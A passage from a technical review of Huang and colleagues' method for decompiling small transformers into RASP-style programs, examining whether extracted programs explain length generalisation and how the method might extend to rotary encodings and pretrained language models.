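| Sort | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Copy without repeats | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Copy in reverse | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Copy with unique bigrams | 7 | 7 | 4 | – |
| Interleaved majority | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

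The programs are most consistent for finding the most frequent token or bit, where a single average is enough and leaves little room for variation. All the sorting models kept the same connections but produced two different programs, so the difference must come from the naming step. Reverse copying gave four programs, and even models with the same connections had noticeably different matrices.

These four programs don't necessarily count against the method. The networks may have learned different algorithms, as we would expect from the results of Wen and colleagues, or the extraction may have chosen arbitrarily among several programs that fit each network. Repeating the whole extraction on each of the nine models would help to tell which. If each model yielded the same program each time, the differences would probably come from the models.

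### Tests with a known answer

Repeating an extraction can't reveal an error that the method makes every time. To find such errors, we need to test the method on networks whose algorithm we already know, such as the Tracr models on which Thurnherr and Riesen tested their translator. Comparing the extracted program with the known algorithm shows which steps the extractor missed or wrongly added.

Such a test could include models designed to mislead the extractor. A compiled model with two redundant mechanisms would test whether the extractor finds both, and a model that looks up memorised answers would test whether the extractor outputs a rule that the model does not use. Huang and colleagues instead decompile ordinary trained models, whose true algorithms are unknown.

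Tracr's models would be too easy a test in one respect, because they have no layer normalisation, so Huang and colleagues' method would skip the step at which it most often fails. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, provides more realistic models. It starts with six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva turned each program into a transformer, then generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights, constrained to keep the same algorithm. All 600 variants are at least 96% accurate. An extractor for GPT-2-style models would need some adaptation, because every position in these transformers can see the whole list.

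### When two interpretations are the same

An extracted program need not have the same code as the original to match it, since one can write the same algorithm in many ways. But producing the same outputs is not enough, as XOR shows. Sun and Toneva propose an intermediate definition, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

No one can list every such model, so they estimate equivalence by sampling. Their test, called Congruity, compares two models without requiring a description of either algorithm:

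1. Make variants of both models by changing components that have no effect on the task. These variants should still use the same algorithm as their originals.
2. Check whether two variants of the first model are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one model's internal vectors into the other's.
3. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat both comparisons many times.

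Each "yes" counts as 1, so a round scores between 0 and 2. If *s̄* is the average per round, the result is

$$1 - |\bar{s} - 1|$$

If both models use the same algorithm, a model's own variants should be closer only about half the time, so *s̄* and the result are both about 1. If the algorithms differ and a model's own variants are always closer, *s̄* is 2 and the result is 0.

On the 600 variants, the result averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detects partial similarity. Sun and Toneva then tried the test on language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, using sentences where the model must name the recipient of an object. Earlier research found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

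Congruity could help to decide whether the four programs extracted from the models for reverse copying are different algorithms or different ways of writing the same one. It would not show that any of the programs is correct, and it depends on knowing which components are irrelevant to the task. If pruning has wrongly discarded a backup mechanism, changing that mechanism could produce a variant that no longer uses the original algorithm, and the comparison would be misleading.

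## Testing whether the program explains success on longer inputs

A faithful program shows how a model gets its answers, but that doesn't establish that the program is why the model works on long inputs. If the program is the reason, models that generalise should contain a short program and models that fail should not. Huang and colleagues compared the two groups and found that, on the algorithmic tasks, whether a model contained a short program separated them perfectly.

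### Results on the algorithmic tasks

Huang and colleagues trained models on eleven algorithmic tasks. A model counts as generalising if it gets at least 90% of the inputs with 101 to 150 tokens completely right. The table shows this percentage for each of the 20 fully trained models. At least one model generalised on eight of the tasks, and all eight yielded a program. The other three tasks, copying with repeated tokens, parity and addition, yielded neither a generalising model nor a program.

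| Task | Models that yielded a program | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 98.4, 99.7 | – |
| More frequent bit | 100 | – |
| Interleaved majority | 91.7, 97.9 | 19.5 |
| Sort | 100 | – |
| Count | 94.8, 99.3 | 0 |
| Copy without repeats | 99.1 | 0 |
| Copy in reverse | 99.2, 99.6 | 0 |
| Copy with unique bigrams | 99.7 | 0 |
| Copy with repeats | – | 0 |
| Parity | – | 63.2 |
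| Addition | – | 0 |

Model size does not explain the split. Two of the counting models have one layer, four heads and a width of 256, and differ only in the learning rate, the size of each training step. The one with the smaller rate scored 94.8% and yielded a program, while the other scored zero and did not. In reverse copying, a two-layer and a four-layer model both yielded programs, but another two-layer model with more heads failed.

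The three tasks in the bottom rows are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because two of the models had not fully learned their tasks even at the training lengths. The addition model got only half of the short inputs right, and the parity model got 93.9% right. Only the model for copying with repeats was perfect on short inputs and failed on long ones.

On sorting, by contrast, the model did better on longer lists, getting 100% of them right compared with 97.8% of the short ones. The numbers come from a fixed set of 150 and never repeat within a list, so a list of more than 100 numbers contains over two-thirds of the set, and the next larger number is usually one or two higher. The extracted program favours numbers just above the current one, so it probably handles long lists more easily than short ones.

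### Formal languages and the five exceptions

The results are less clear for the formal languages. Only nine of the 14 languages on which models generalised yielded a program. The three models that failed to generalise yielded none, although one of them got 88.3% of the longest strings right, just short of the 90% threshold.

The models for all five exceptions got 100% of the strings right in every length range, so these are not borderline cases. Three of the languages also closely resemble ones for which the method worked.

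| Language without a program | Similar language with a program |
|---|---|
| Brackets nested up to three deep | Brackets nested up to two, four or twelve deep |
| Only a's, their number divisible by four | Only a's, their number even |
| Repetitions of "abab" | Repetitions of "10" |
| No three 0s in a row | – |
| The last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | – |

In all five cases, the method failed when it replaced the division in layer normalisation with a constant. The first four languages each have a program in the extended C-RASP, so the task itself doesn't explain those failures. The model may run a different program, no short program, or the expected program in a form that D-RASP can't express.

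The bracket language shows how the last of these could happen. The difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets shrinks as the string grows, and the division in layer normalisation could enlarge it enough for the next MLP to use easily. A model that relied on this division would have a good method for long strings but still fail the linear layer-norm assumption. Huang and colleagues have not tested this explanation. They also tried only one model for each language, and a different random initialisation might have produced a bracket model that does not need the division.

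The last language in the table, known as flip-flop, has no C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues point out that the failed extraction agrees with this prediction. But D-RASP is more permissive than C-RASP when it can use `pos`. A few lines are enough for flip-flop:

```
1. recent = select(k=pos, op=rising)
2. skip_2 = select(k=token, op=very low for "2")
3. last   = aggregate(s=recent+skip_2, v=token)
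4. scores = project(last)
```

Line 1 gives later positions higher scores and line 2 rules out the 2s, so line 3 retrieves the last symbol that is not a 2. Line 4 allows the string to end if that symbol is a 0. A constant would mark the other symbols as always allowed. The extended C-RASP excludes this program because the scores in line 1 depend on position over unlimited distances. Because a short D-RASP program exists, the failed extraction shows only that the method could not turn this particular network into one.

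Huang and colleagues interpret a failed extraction differently depending on whether the model generalises. When it does not, they call the failure a "scientific insight" about transformers. But in their conference slides, they say that the method applies only to generalising models that actually implement RASP algorithms. Under that condition, a generalising model from which no program can be extracted could never count against the explanation. If a failed extraction is evidence that a model lacks a short program, it should also be evidence that the five exceptions lack one.

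### Eighty models with different starting points

The perfect split among the algorithmic models also depends on which models Huang and colleagues kept. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best across all the sizes and training settings they tried. For some tasks, they added models with other architectures and different results. Apart from the parity model, no fully trained model in the first table scores between 19.5% and 91.7%, and leaving out intermediate cases makes any association look clearer.

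This selection does not affect the ten models per task that differ only in their random starting point. Huang and colleagues reported how many of these models generalised and how many yielded a program, but not which ones did both. The totals still limit how many models could have done one without the other.

| Task | Generalised | Yielded a program | Possible disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 0 |
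| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Copy with unique bigrams | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy in reverse | 8 | 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Copy without repeats | 7 | 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Interleaved majority | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 56 | 56 | 6 to 16 |

For copying without repeats, seven models generalised and seven yielded programs. These could be the same seven models, but as few as four could have done both. In that case, three models generalised without yielding a program, and three others yielded a program but did not generalise. Across all tasks, at least 64 and at most 74 of the 80 models did both or neither.

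At least three models generalised without yielding a program, all on copying with unique bigrams. At least three others yielded a program without generalising, two on interleaved majority and one on reverse copying. The project website's claim that models which do not generalise "cannot be decompiled" is therefore too strong.

Those three models may have come close to generalising. A score of 89% on the longest inputs counts as a failure, and the interleaved-majority model that Huang and colleagues kept, which has the same settings as these ten, scored only 91.7%. Publishing the individual scores would show whether the programs came from models that almost generalised or from models that failed badly.

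The table also shows that some of the kept models are unusual. None of the ten interleaved-majority models generalised, and only one of the ten counting models did, even though they used the same settings as models that succeeded in the first table. The claim that transformers generalise on these eight tasks therefore means that some training run succeeds on each task, and for counting such runs may be rare.

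Much of the agreement comes from tasks on which every model succeeded. The 30 models for finding the most frequent token, finding the more frequent bit and sorting all generalised and all yielded programs, so they can't show whether one outcome varies with the other. Only counting, copying without repeats and reverse copying had both models that generalised and models that did not. Of the 30 models for these three tasks, somewhere between 1 and 11 had one outcome without the other. Results for each model would settle whether the association is strong or weak when the task and settings are held fixed.

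### The same models during training

Huang and colleagues also saved two copying models at several points in training. The next table gives the percentage of answers that were completely right in each of three length ranges. It omits four earlier checkpoints of the second model, from steps 500 to 1,900, which did worse than those shown and yielded no program.

| Model and training step | Up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | Average | Program |
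|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without repeats, 1,100 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | no |
| Without repeats, 1,200 | 92.5 | 44.2 | 0.4 | 45.7 | no |
| Without repeats, 1,300 | 99.4 | 93.7 | 50.8 | 81.3 | no |
| Without repeats, 1,400 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 81.0 | 93.4 | no |
| Without repeats, final | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | yes |
| Unique bigrams, 2,100 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 44.3 | 75.5 | no |
| Unique bigrams, 2,200 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 74.2 | 89.5 | no |
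| Unique bigrams, 3,300 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | yes |

Both models learned to handle short inputs slightly before long ones. At step 1,400, the model for copying without repeats was right on four out of five of the longest inputs, but the method could not extract a program from it. Either the model reached this accuracy without the program, or it already had the right mechanism but still depended on layer normalisation.

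We can't use the timing to distinguish these possibilities, because accuracy rose on long inputs and also reached 100% on short ones between the last checkpoint without a program and the next one with a program. Huang and colleagues conclude only that layer normalisation matters in these two models until they are perfect at the training lengths. More checkpoints after that point would be useful. If a model were already perfect on short inputs and its accuracy on long ones jumped when a program became extractable, that would link the program much more specifically to success on longer inputs.

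### Why failing models are hard to match

A program has to match the model's answers, including the wrong ones, with an accuracy of at least 0.9 on inputs of up to 150 tokens. When each input has a single right answer, a program that solves the task perfectly matches the model exactly when the model is right, so its match accuracy equals the model's task accuracy. If the model gets 80% of inputs right, the correct program's match accuracy is only 0.8, so it can't be the program extracted.

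The averages in the table of checkpoints estimate this limit if input lengths are spread evenly up to 150. At step 1,300, the correct program for copying without repeats would match the model on about 81% of inputs. Even if the model contained a slightly unreliable version of this program, the method would report a failure unless it could also reproduce the model's errors.

The same calculation applies to all the algorithmic models. Huang and colleagues list 18 models without a program, counting checkpoints, and the average is below 90% for 17 of them. The perfect split between models with and without a program therefore partly results from the criterion. A program for a generalising model only has to do the task, but for most of the failing models it would also have to make the same mistakes, and there is little reason to expect such a program to be short.

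The remaining case is the copying model at step 1,400. Its average is 93.4%, so the correct program would have passed, and the failure is evidence about the network. The same is true of the formal-language model that scored 88.3% on the longest strings.

Fitting and testing programs only on inputs of up to 50 tokens removes this problem. The six models in that control are almost always right on these inputs, so a correct program could easily reach the threshold. Three of the six became decompilable, so the criterion may account for about half of the failures in this group, though six models are too few to estimate a rate. An interleaved-majority model with 100% accuracy on short inputs and 19.5% on the longest also seems to fit the group's description, but it is not among the six.

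The three models that still failed are good evidence for the explanation. They solve short inputs almost perfectly but fail on long ones, and the method can't reduce what they do to a program.

The three rescued models are harder to interpret. On short inputs, each has a computation that still works when layer normalisation is made linear, yet none of them generalises to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues did not interpret the resulting programs, because the programs do not match the models on long inputs, but reading them could still be useful. A counting program might contain a stopping rule that works only for short sequences, which would explain the failure. Or it might be the same program that successful models contain, with layer normalisation disturbing it as the input grows. In that case, having the right program would not be enough for length generalisation.

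### Layer normalisation as a common cause

Huang and colleagues use the layer-norm test as their measure of whether a model is decompilable, and nearly every model that passed it also yielded a program. Strictly, then, their main result is an association between generalising to longer inputs and working without the division in layer normalisation.

Passing the test and generalising to longer inputs could have the same cause. Suppose the standard deviation of a model's internal vectors is 2 for inputs of every length. Dividing by a constant 2 then works as well as real layer normalisation, and the later components always receive vectors of familiar size, which should help on long inputs. In another model, the standard deviation might be 2 at 50 tokens and 1 at 150. Any constant is then wrong by a large factor at one of the two lengths, and the later components must handle relationships between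 signals that they never encountered in training. The first model would pass the test and generalise, and the second would do neither, even if their procedures were equally complicated.

Huang and colleagues observed that layer normalisation becomes important on longer inputs in the three rescued models, which is consistent with this account. A simple check would be to measure the standard deviations at different lengths, in models that generalise and in models that do not.

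They have some evidence that layer normalisation is only part of the explanation. They again pruned the models that had failed the test, this time leaving layer normalisation as it was. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach a match accuracy of 0.9, so they seem to be more complicated in other ways too. But this comparison also used inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that fails on long inputs may need many connections just to reproduce its errors there.

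Training models without layer normalisation would remove the obstacle. Every such model has an exact D-RASP translation, so the only remaining question is how far that translation can be pruned. The experiment would also be closer to the theory, since the 2024 framework by Huang and colleagues omits layer normalisation on the grounds that it plays no important role in the results. The association between short programs and generalisation would be far more convincing if generalising models still had much shorter programs than failing ones when compared only at lengths where both are accurate.

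### How a program without length can still fail

A model that runs the right program can still fail on long inputs, because it carries out each step with softmax and learned parameters. A program line such as "attend to the position after the earlier occurrence of this token" applies to inputs of any length, but the attention head that implements it works only up to some length.

Suppose that the head gives the right position a score *s* points above all the others, which have equal scores. Among *n* positions, its attention weight is

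$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

With the 5-point advantage from the earlier example, the attention weight is 0.75 among 50 positions and 0.50 among 150. Each of the other positions receives very little weight, but their combined share grows as the input gets longer. Keeping the weight at 0.9 requires an advantage of 6.1 among 50 positions, 7.2 among 150 and 9.1 among 1,000. The required advantage grows with the logarithm of the length. A head with fixed parameters can't provide this unless its scores happen to increase with length.

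The 2024 theory avoids the problem by multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the input length, which changes the term *e<sup>s</sup>* to *n<sup>s</sup>*. With an advantage of 2 before this scaling, the weight is 0.98 among 50 positions and 0.99 among 150, so attention becomes more concentrated as the input grows. The models that Huang and colleagues decompiled use ordinary softmax without the scaling, as does D-RASP, so the theorem assumes a protection against dilution that these models lack.

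Dilution does not always change the answer. In copying without repeats, a weight of 0.50 on the right token still far exceeds the 0.003 that each of the other 149 positions receives, and the model outputs the token with the highest score. The trouble starts when the diluted signal competes with something that does not shrink, such as the constant that the copying program adds to the score of the end marker. Suppose, for illustration, that a model multiplies the retrieved share by 20 and that the constant is 5:

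| Positions | Weight on the right token | Its score | Score for the end marker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 15 | 5 | right token |
| 150 | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | right token |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 5 | end marker |

This model would stop too early once it had more than about 450 positions to attend to. The program with primitives would not, because its attention is not diluted at any realistic length, so it would wrongly predict that the model succeeds on these longer inputs.

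Counting by averages has a similar limit. If one letter occurs once more often than another in a string of *n* letters, their shares differ by only 1/*n*. If the model multiplies this difference by 40, the more frequent letter leads by 0.8 at 50 letters and by 0.27 at 150. If the model also has a built-in preference of 0.1 for the less frequent letter, it will get such close cases right when the string is shorter than 400 letters and wrong when it is longer.

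This could explain a decline in the trained models. Of the 13 algorithmic models and checkpoints that yielded a program, 11 did worse on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens than on inputs of 51 to 100. The largest drop, from 99.6% to 91.7%, was in one of the interleaved-majority models. In copying, longer answers also allow more mistakes, which would lower the score even if each step stayed equally reliable. Answer length can't explain the drop from 99.7% to 98.4% in the one-layer model for the most frequent token, because that model gives a single-token answer.

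An idealised program cannot predict this decline, because its steps are exact. The pruned program might, because it keeps the model's learned attention scores and constants. However, testing it far beyond 150 tokens would require new models. The published plots show positions 0 to 153 for the most-frequent-token model and up to 302 for copying without repeats, and the models have no position embeddings for much longer inputs.

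### Looking for the steps of a known program

*Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, starts with a RASP-L program that solves a task and searches a trained transformer for the program's intermediate results. Each line of such a program produces a sequence as long as the input, as Zhou and colleagues explain, so there is a definite value to look for at every position. In the program for copying without repeats, for example, one of these values is the previous token.

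The search uses linear probes, which are matrices fitted on examples to predict the program's value from the model's internal vector at the same position. If a probe predicts well on new examples, the vector contains the value in a simple form. For several algorithms, the study found the values that the RASP-L program predicts.

A probe can read a value, such as the previous token, from a vector even if no later component uses that value. The study therefore also intervened on the directions in the model's internal space that the probes read from, and found them crucial for high task accuracy. It concludes that these mechanisms are responsible for success on inputs unlike those in training.

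A drop in task accuracy is not enough to support this conclusion. If disrupting the directions harms short and long inputs equally, the model needs the values to do the task at all, but they may have no special role in generalisation. The decisive test is to compare models that generalise with models that are perfect on short inputs but fail on long ones. If the same values are present in both groups and matter just as much, their presence can't explain the difference.

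Unlike decompilation, probing doesn't require linear layer normalisation. Researchers could therefore use it on the bracket model for depth three, on the three bigram-copying models that generalised without yielding a program, and on the copying model at step 1,400. Finding the expected steps in these models would suggest that decompilation had missed their programs.

### An experiment that could show the cause

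To show that the program causes success on long inputs, researchers have to change a step of the program inside the model and predict what happens at each length. One such change, based on dilution, is to multiply the scores of one attention head by a constant. This is gentler than removing a step completely, which is too crude because it usually makes the model fail on short inputs as well.

In the illustrative copying model above, the right position leads by 5 points, and the end marker wins once the attention weight falls below 0.25. By the formula for *w*, this happens when *n* − 1 exceeds 3*e<sup>s</sup>*.

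| Scores multiplied by | Advantage | Weight among 50 positions | Copying should fail beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.53 | about 165 positions |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.75 | about 450 positions |
| 1.2 | 6 | 0.89 | about 1,200 positions |

All three versions should copy correctly at 50 positions. They should differ only on longer inputs, in a definite order and at lengths that the researchers calculate in advance from the pruned program's learned numbers. Making the same change to a head that pruning removed should not have this effect. If these predictions held for many models and several tasks, it would be hard to argue that the program merely accompanies generalisation.

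The experiment would show that an existing model's success on long inputs depends on the program, but not that models generalise because training gave them this program instead of another. To test that, researchers would have to influence what training produces. They could train many pairs of models, each pair from the same starting point, and penalise the program's attention pattern in one model of each pair, continuing until both are equally accurate on short inputs. If the explanation is right, the penalised models should do worse on long inputs, provided that they have found another method. A penalty could also have this effect merely by making training harder, so researchers would need a third group of models with an equally strong penalty on an attention pattern that the program does not use.

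Another strong test would be to repair a failing model. The two one-layer counting models would suit this test because they are the same size, but one generalises and the other fails. Researchers could replace the failing model's stopping rule with the one from the successful model's program and leave everything else unchanged. If the repaired model then counted correctly at 150 tokens, the step missing from its original rule would have caused the failure.

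## Applying the method to other architectures and to language models

Current language models have far more layers and tokens than the small GPT-2-style models that Huang and colleagues decompiled, they learn many tasks at once, and most represent positions differently. Huang and colleagues used absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own vector, mainly because the theory of length generalisation is most complete for this type. They add that much interpretability research uses GPT-2, and that models without position information are a special case in which all the absolute embeddings are zero.

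### Rotary and relative positions

Rotary position encoding, which the Llama and Qwen language models use, adds nothing to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the rotation for position *i*, the attention score becomes

$$a_{ij} = (R_i Q y_i)\cdot(R_j K y_j) = y_i^\top Q^\top R_{j-i} K\, y_j$$

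The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the positions. In the `select` step of the translation, a head therefore has a separate table of token-pair scores for each distance instead of a single table. For an alphabet of 150 numbers and 150 possible distances, that is 150 tables of 22,500 entries each. D-RASP could express this by combining every variable with `pos`, but the combined variables would be very large. A new form of `select` whose matrix depends on distance would be more practical.

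The rest of the translation stays the same, because the rotation doesn't affect the values that a head averages. The full program gets shorter, since `pos` no longer starts any paths. By the line-counting rule of Huang and colleagues, a four-layer model with four heads per layer would need about 4.1 million lines instead of 16.2 million. Pruning would need an additional test of whether one table is enough for all distances.

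Some relative encodings already fit D-RASP. ALiBi, for example, lowers each score by an amount proportional to the distance, *m*(*i* − *j*). The *mi* term is the same for all keys, so softmax cancels it. This leaves *mj*, a key-only `select` line whose scores rise with *j*.

The theory is less complete for rotary encoding and ALiBi. The guarantee that a C-RASP program leads to length generalisation covers only transformers with absolute position embeddings or none. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, cite an earlier proof that the extended C-RASP can express transformers with rotary encoding or ALiBi. They therefore expect such models to fail on tasks without a program, but the proof doesn't guarantee success on tasks that have one. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head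 Attention* (2026) proves that if a head's positional preference depends only on distance and has a single peak, the head can't generalise on a task where the required distance grows with the input. For example, a head whose preference peaks 40 positions back can copy a string of 40 tokens by position, but not one of 80.

### Gated MLPs, many layers and large vocabularies

Compiling programs into current models runs into similar obstacles. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) notes that RASP and Tracr compilation assumes absolute positions, MLPs with biases and no normalisation, and that modern designs violate all three assumptions. For decompilation, the main changes would be these:

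| Feature | Translation | Pruning | Naming and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLPs | unchanged if each MLP stays whole | MLPs are harder to split | more operations with several inputs |
| RMSNorm (normalisation without subtracting the mean) | simpler matrix | still has to replace the division with a constant | unchanged |
| Many layers | program grows exponentially | more connections and paths | more variables without readable entries |
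| Large vocabulary | much larger tables | no additional gates | tables too large to read |

A gated MLP multiplies two signals computed from its input, and a product of two inputs cannot be split into a sum of functions of one input each. Ordinary MLPs can also approximate products, but gating makes products easy to compute, so splitting would probably fail more often in gated MLPs.

Depth has a much larger effect. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its full D-RASP program would have more than 10<sup>26</sup> lines, even if each MLP were kept whole. Pruning can begin with connections between components, as Li and Janson did for GPT-2 Small, but the number of paths through the remaining components can still grow exponentially with depth. A deep model could also have many paths from one MLP through an attention head to another MLP, and therefore many variables without readable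 entries, which the programs from the small models did not have.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a single table of token pairs would have about 2.5 billion entries. A computer can work with the smaller matrices whose product is the table, but a person would need some way to group the tokens before reading the table.

### One task or the whole model

Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data are so varied. They think it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular algorithmic tasks.

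Researchers would extract such a sub-program by choosing a set of prompts, such as lists of distinct words to copy, and pruning everything that does not affect the model's answers to them. If every prompt had the same wording, pruning could replace the model's processing of that wording with constants, and the program might not work for a differently worded request. Researchers would have to vary the prompts' wording as well as their length, or they would get a program as narrow as the circuits that Huang and colleagues want to improve on.

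The main reason to expect sub-programs in language models is that these models contain induction heads, which do the same job as the extracted program for copying distinct tokens. Anthropic researchers first found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then looked for them in large models and argued that they play a major role in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt. They defined an induction head by its copying behaviour alone, because MLPs make the weights of large models hard to analyse. They then tried to show that heads with this behaviour also use the mechanism found in small models.

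An induction head in a large model is therefore good evidence that the model performs one operation, but not that it runs a complete program like the one from the copying model, which also covers how to start and when to stop. Induction heads are only one of the mechanisms involved in in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The two types of head were distinct but correlated in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and the Pythia family.

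### Extraction from pretrained models in 2026

Several groups have looked for algorithms in pretrained models since the decompilation paper appeared, but none of the work described here translates a language model into D-RASP. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described the method as recovering programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks.

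The closest attempt replaces attention patterns with Python code. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model examples of an attention head's pattern and asked it to write a program that predicts the pattern from the text. They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, then chose the best program for each head from the whole library. To measure overlap, they compared the head's and the program's weights token by token, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and other tokens the remaining 0.2, while the program gives the first token 1, the overlap for that row is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

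The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives only 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched quarter of the heads' patterns with programs, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16% on average.

Many of these heads attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested, so they preserve something those models use. But each program specifies only which tokens a head attends to. The original weights still determine what information the head moves and what the MLPs do with it, so the result isn't an algorithm for any task.

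A model may work perfectly with a program inserted and still not use it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) took a GPT-2-scale circuit for quotes, replaced the attention patterns of two heads with programs, and trained the model further to restore its behaviour. After this training the model gave exactly the required answers, but removing both programs did not change its decisions. The training had apparently let other parts of the model take over the programs' role. Huang and colleagues avoid this particular problem by keeping most of the original weights fixed during pruning.

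Other work on pretrained models has identified variables or circuits rather than programs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied predictions of sequences generated by hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states determine the visible symbols. In the language model OLMo-2-1B, probes could read the values that an algorithm would compute, but interventions on those values failed. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) is more encouraging because it identifies a small circuit that a language model reuses across tasks to track progress towards a target length. The model represents length much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when deciding where to break a line. A circuit that serves several tasks would be a good first candidate for decompilation.

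### Whether pretraining removes the limits

Pretraining might give a language model abilities that a small model trained on one task would not learn. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this with copying and retrieval tasks in *Born a Transformer*. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to return the token just before or after a query token. If the query occurs several times, the task specifies whether to use the first or last occurrence. The extended C-RASP has programs for some of these tasks, and asking for the token before the query rather than after it does not change whether a program exists.

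The first experiment tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) with five examples in the prompt, using strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. A separate experiment fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | Has a program | Llama and Qwen, from examples | GPT-2, fine-tuned, longer inputs |
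|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to a token that occurs once | yes | better to the right than to the left | perfect |
| Retrieve next to the first occurrence | yes | poor | perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last occurrence | no | poor | accuracy fell |
| Copy distinct tokens | yes | better forwards than backwards | perfect |
| Copy repeated tokens | no | forwards nearly perfect | accuracy fell |

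C-RASP does not predict how well the models do when given examples. They copied repeated tokens forwards almost perfectly, although no C-RASP program exists for this task, and did poorly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which has one. But strings of at most 50 tokens are short for these models, so these results don't test length generalisation. After fine-tuning, the results matched the theory exactly, and the difference between directions largely disappeared. This evidence is stronger, but it comes from a single model with absolute positions, and only from runs whose training loss reached zero.

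Veitsman and colleagues also removed heads to find out why the two directions differ. Copying forwards depends on induction heads, while copying backwards depends on "anti-induction" heads, which retrieve the token before an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the fine-tuned models, removing the relevant type reduced accuracy to zero, and removing the other type had no effect. Pretraining seems to favour induction heads because text more often requires the next word than the previous one.

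Larger models showed the predicted weakness when Veitsman and colleagues had them copy longer passages of random Lorem Ipsum, about 500 tokens each. Errors almost always began at a token that had different successors elsewhere in the passage, where an induction head has no way to select the right one. The models copied passages from recent research papers without errors, perhaps because meaningful text helps to resolve the ambiguity. So a pretrained model can copy ordinary text correctly and still have this limitation.

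### Alphabets that grow with the input

C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, but longer problems often involve more objects as well as more steps. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, introduced C\*-RASP for this case. It divides the alphabet into a fixed part, such as the names of actions, and a growing part, such as numbered objects. A program can recognise a symbol in the fixed part directly, but can only compare symbols in the growing part with each other. The comparison is a conjunction of conditions of the form

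$$c_{j-\delta} = c_{i-\gamma} + \tau$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the symbol at position *i*, and *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are constants. A program can thus check whether "pick up ball 87 in room 12" concerns the same ball and room as an earlier statement, without a separate rule for ball 87. The extracted sorting program, by contrast, works only for its fixed set of numbers.

Sarrof and colleagues prove a length-generalisation guarantee for C\*-RASP, again for an idealised learner. In practice, they shift object numbers by random offsets during training so that every object's embedding gets some training. Huang and colleagues shift positions in the same way.

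They applied C\*-RASP to checking whether a plan is valid. Suppose a plan adds red balls to a bag and removes them. If an action is allowed only when it changes something, a transformer can tell whether the bag has red balls by checking whether additions, including any initial one, exceed removals. Counting fails if redundant actions are allowed, because after "add, add, remove all", additions exceed removals but the bag has no red balls. The model must then find the last relevant action, which C\*-RASP cannot express in general.

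The experimental results matched this prediction. GPT-2-style models trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200 did well when every action had to change something, but their accuracy fell with length when redundant actions were allowed. In Lights Out, where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, models performed at chance, but they generalised perfectly when each action also named the current states of those lights. Naming the states makes the task easier to express, but it also adds information to the plan that the model would otherwise have to work out.

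### Chain-of-thought reasoning on longer problems

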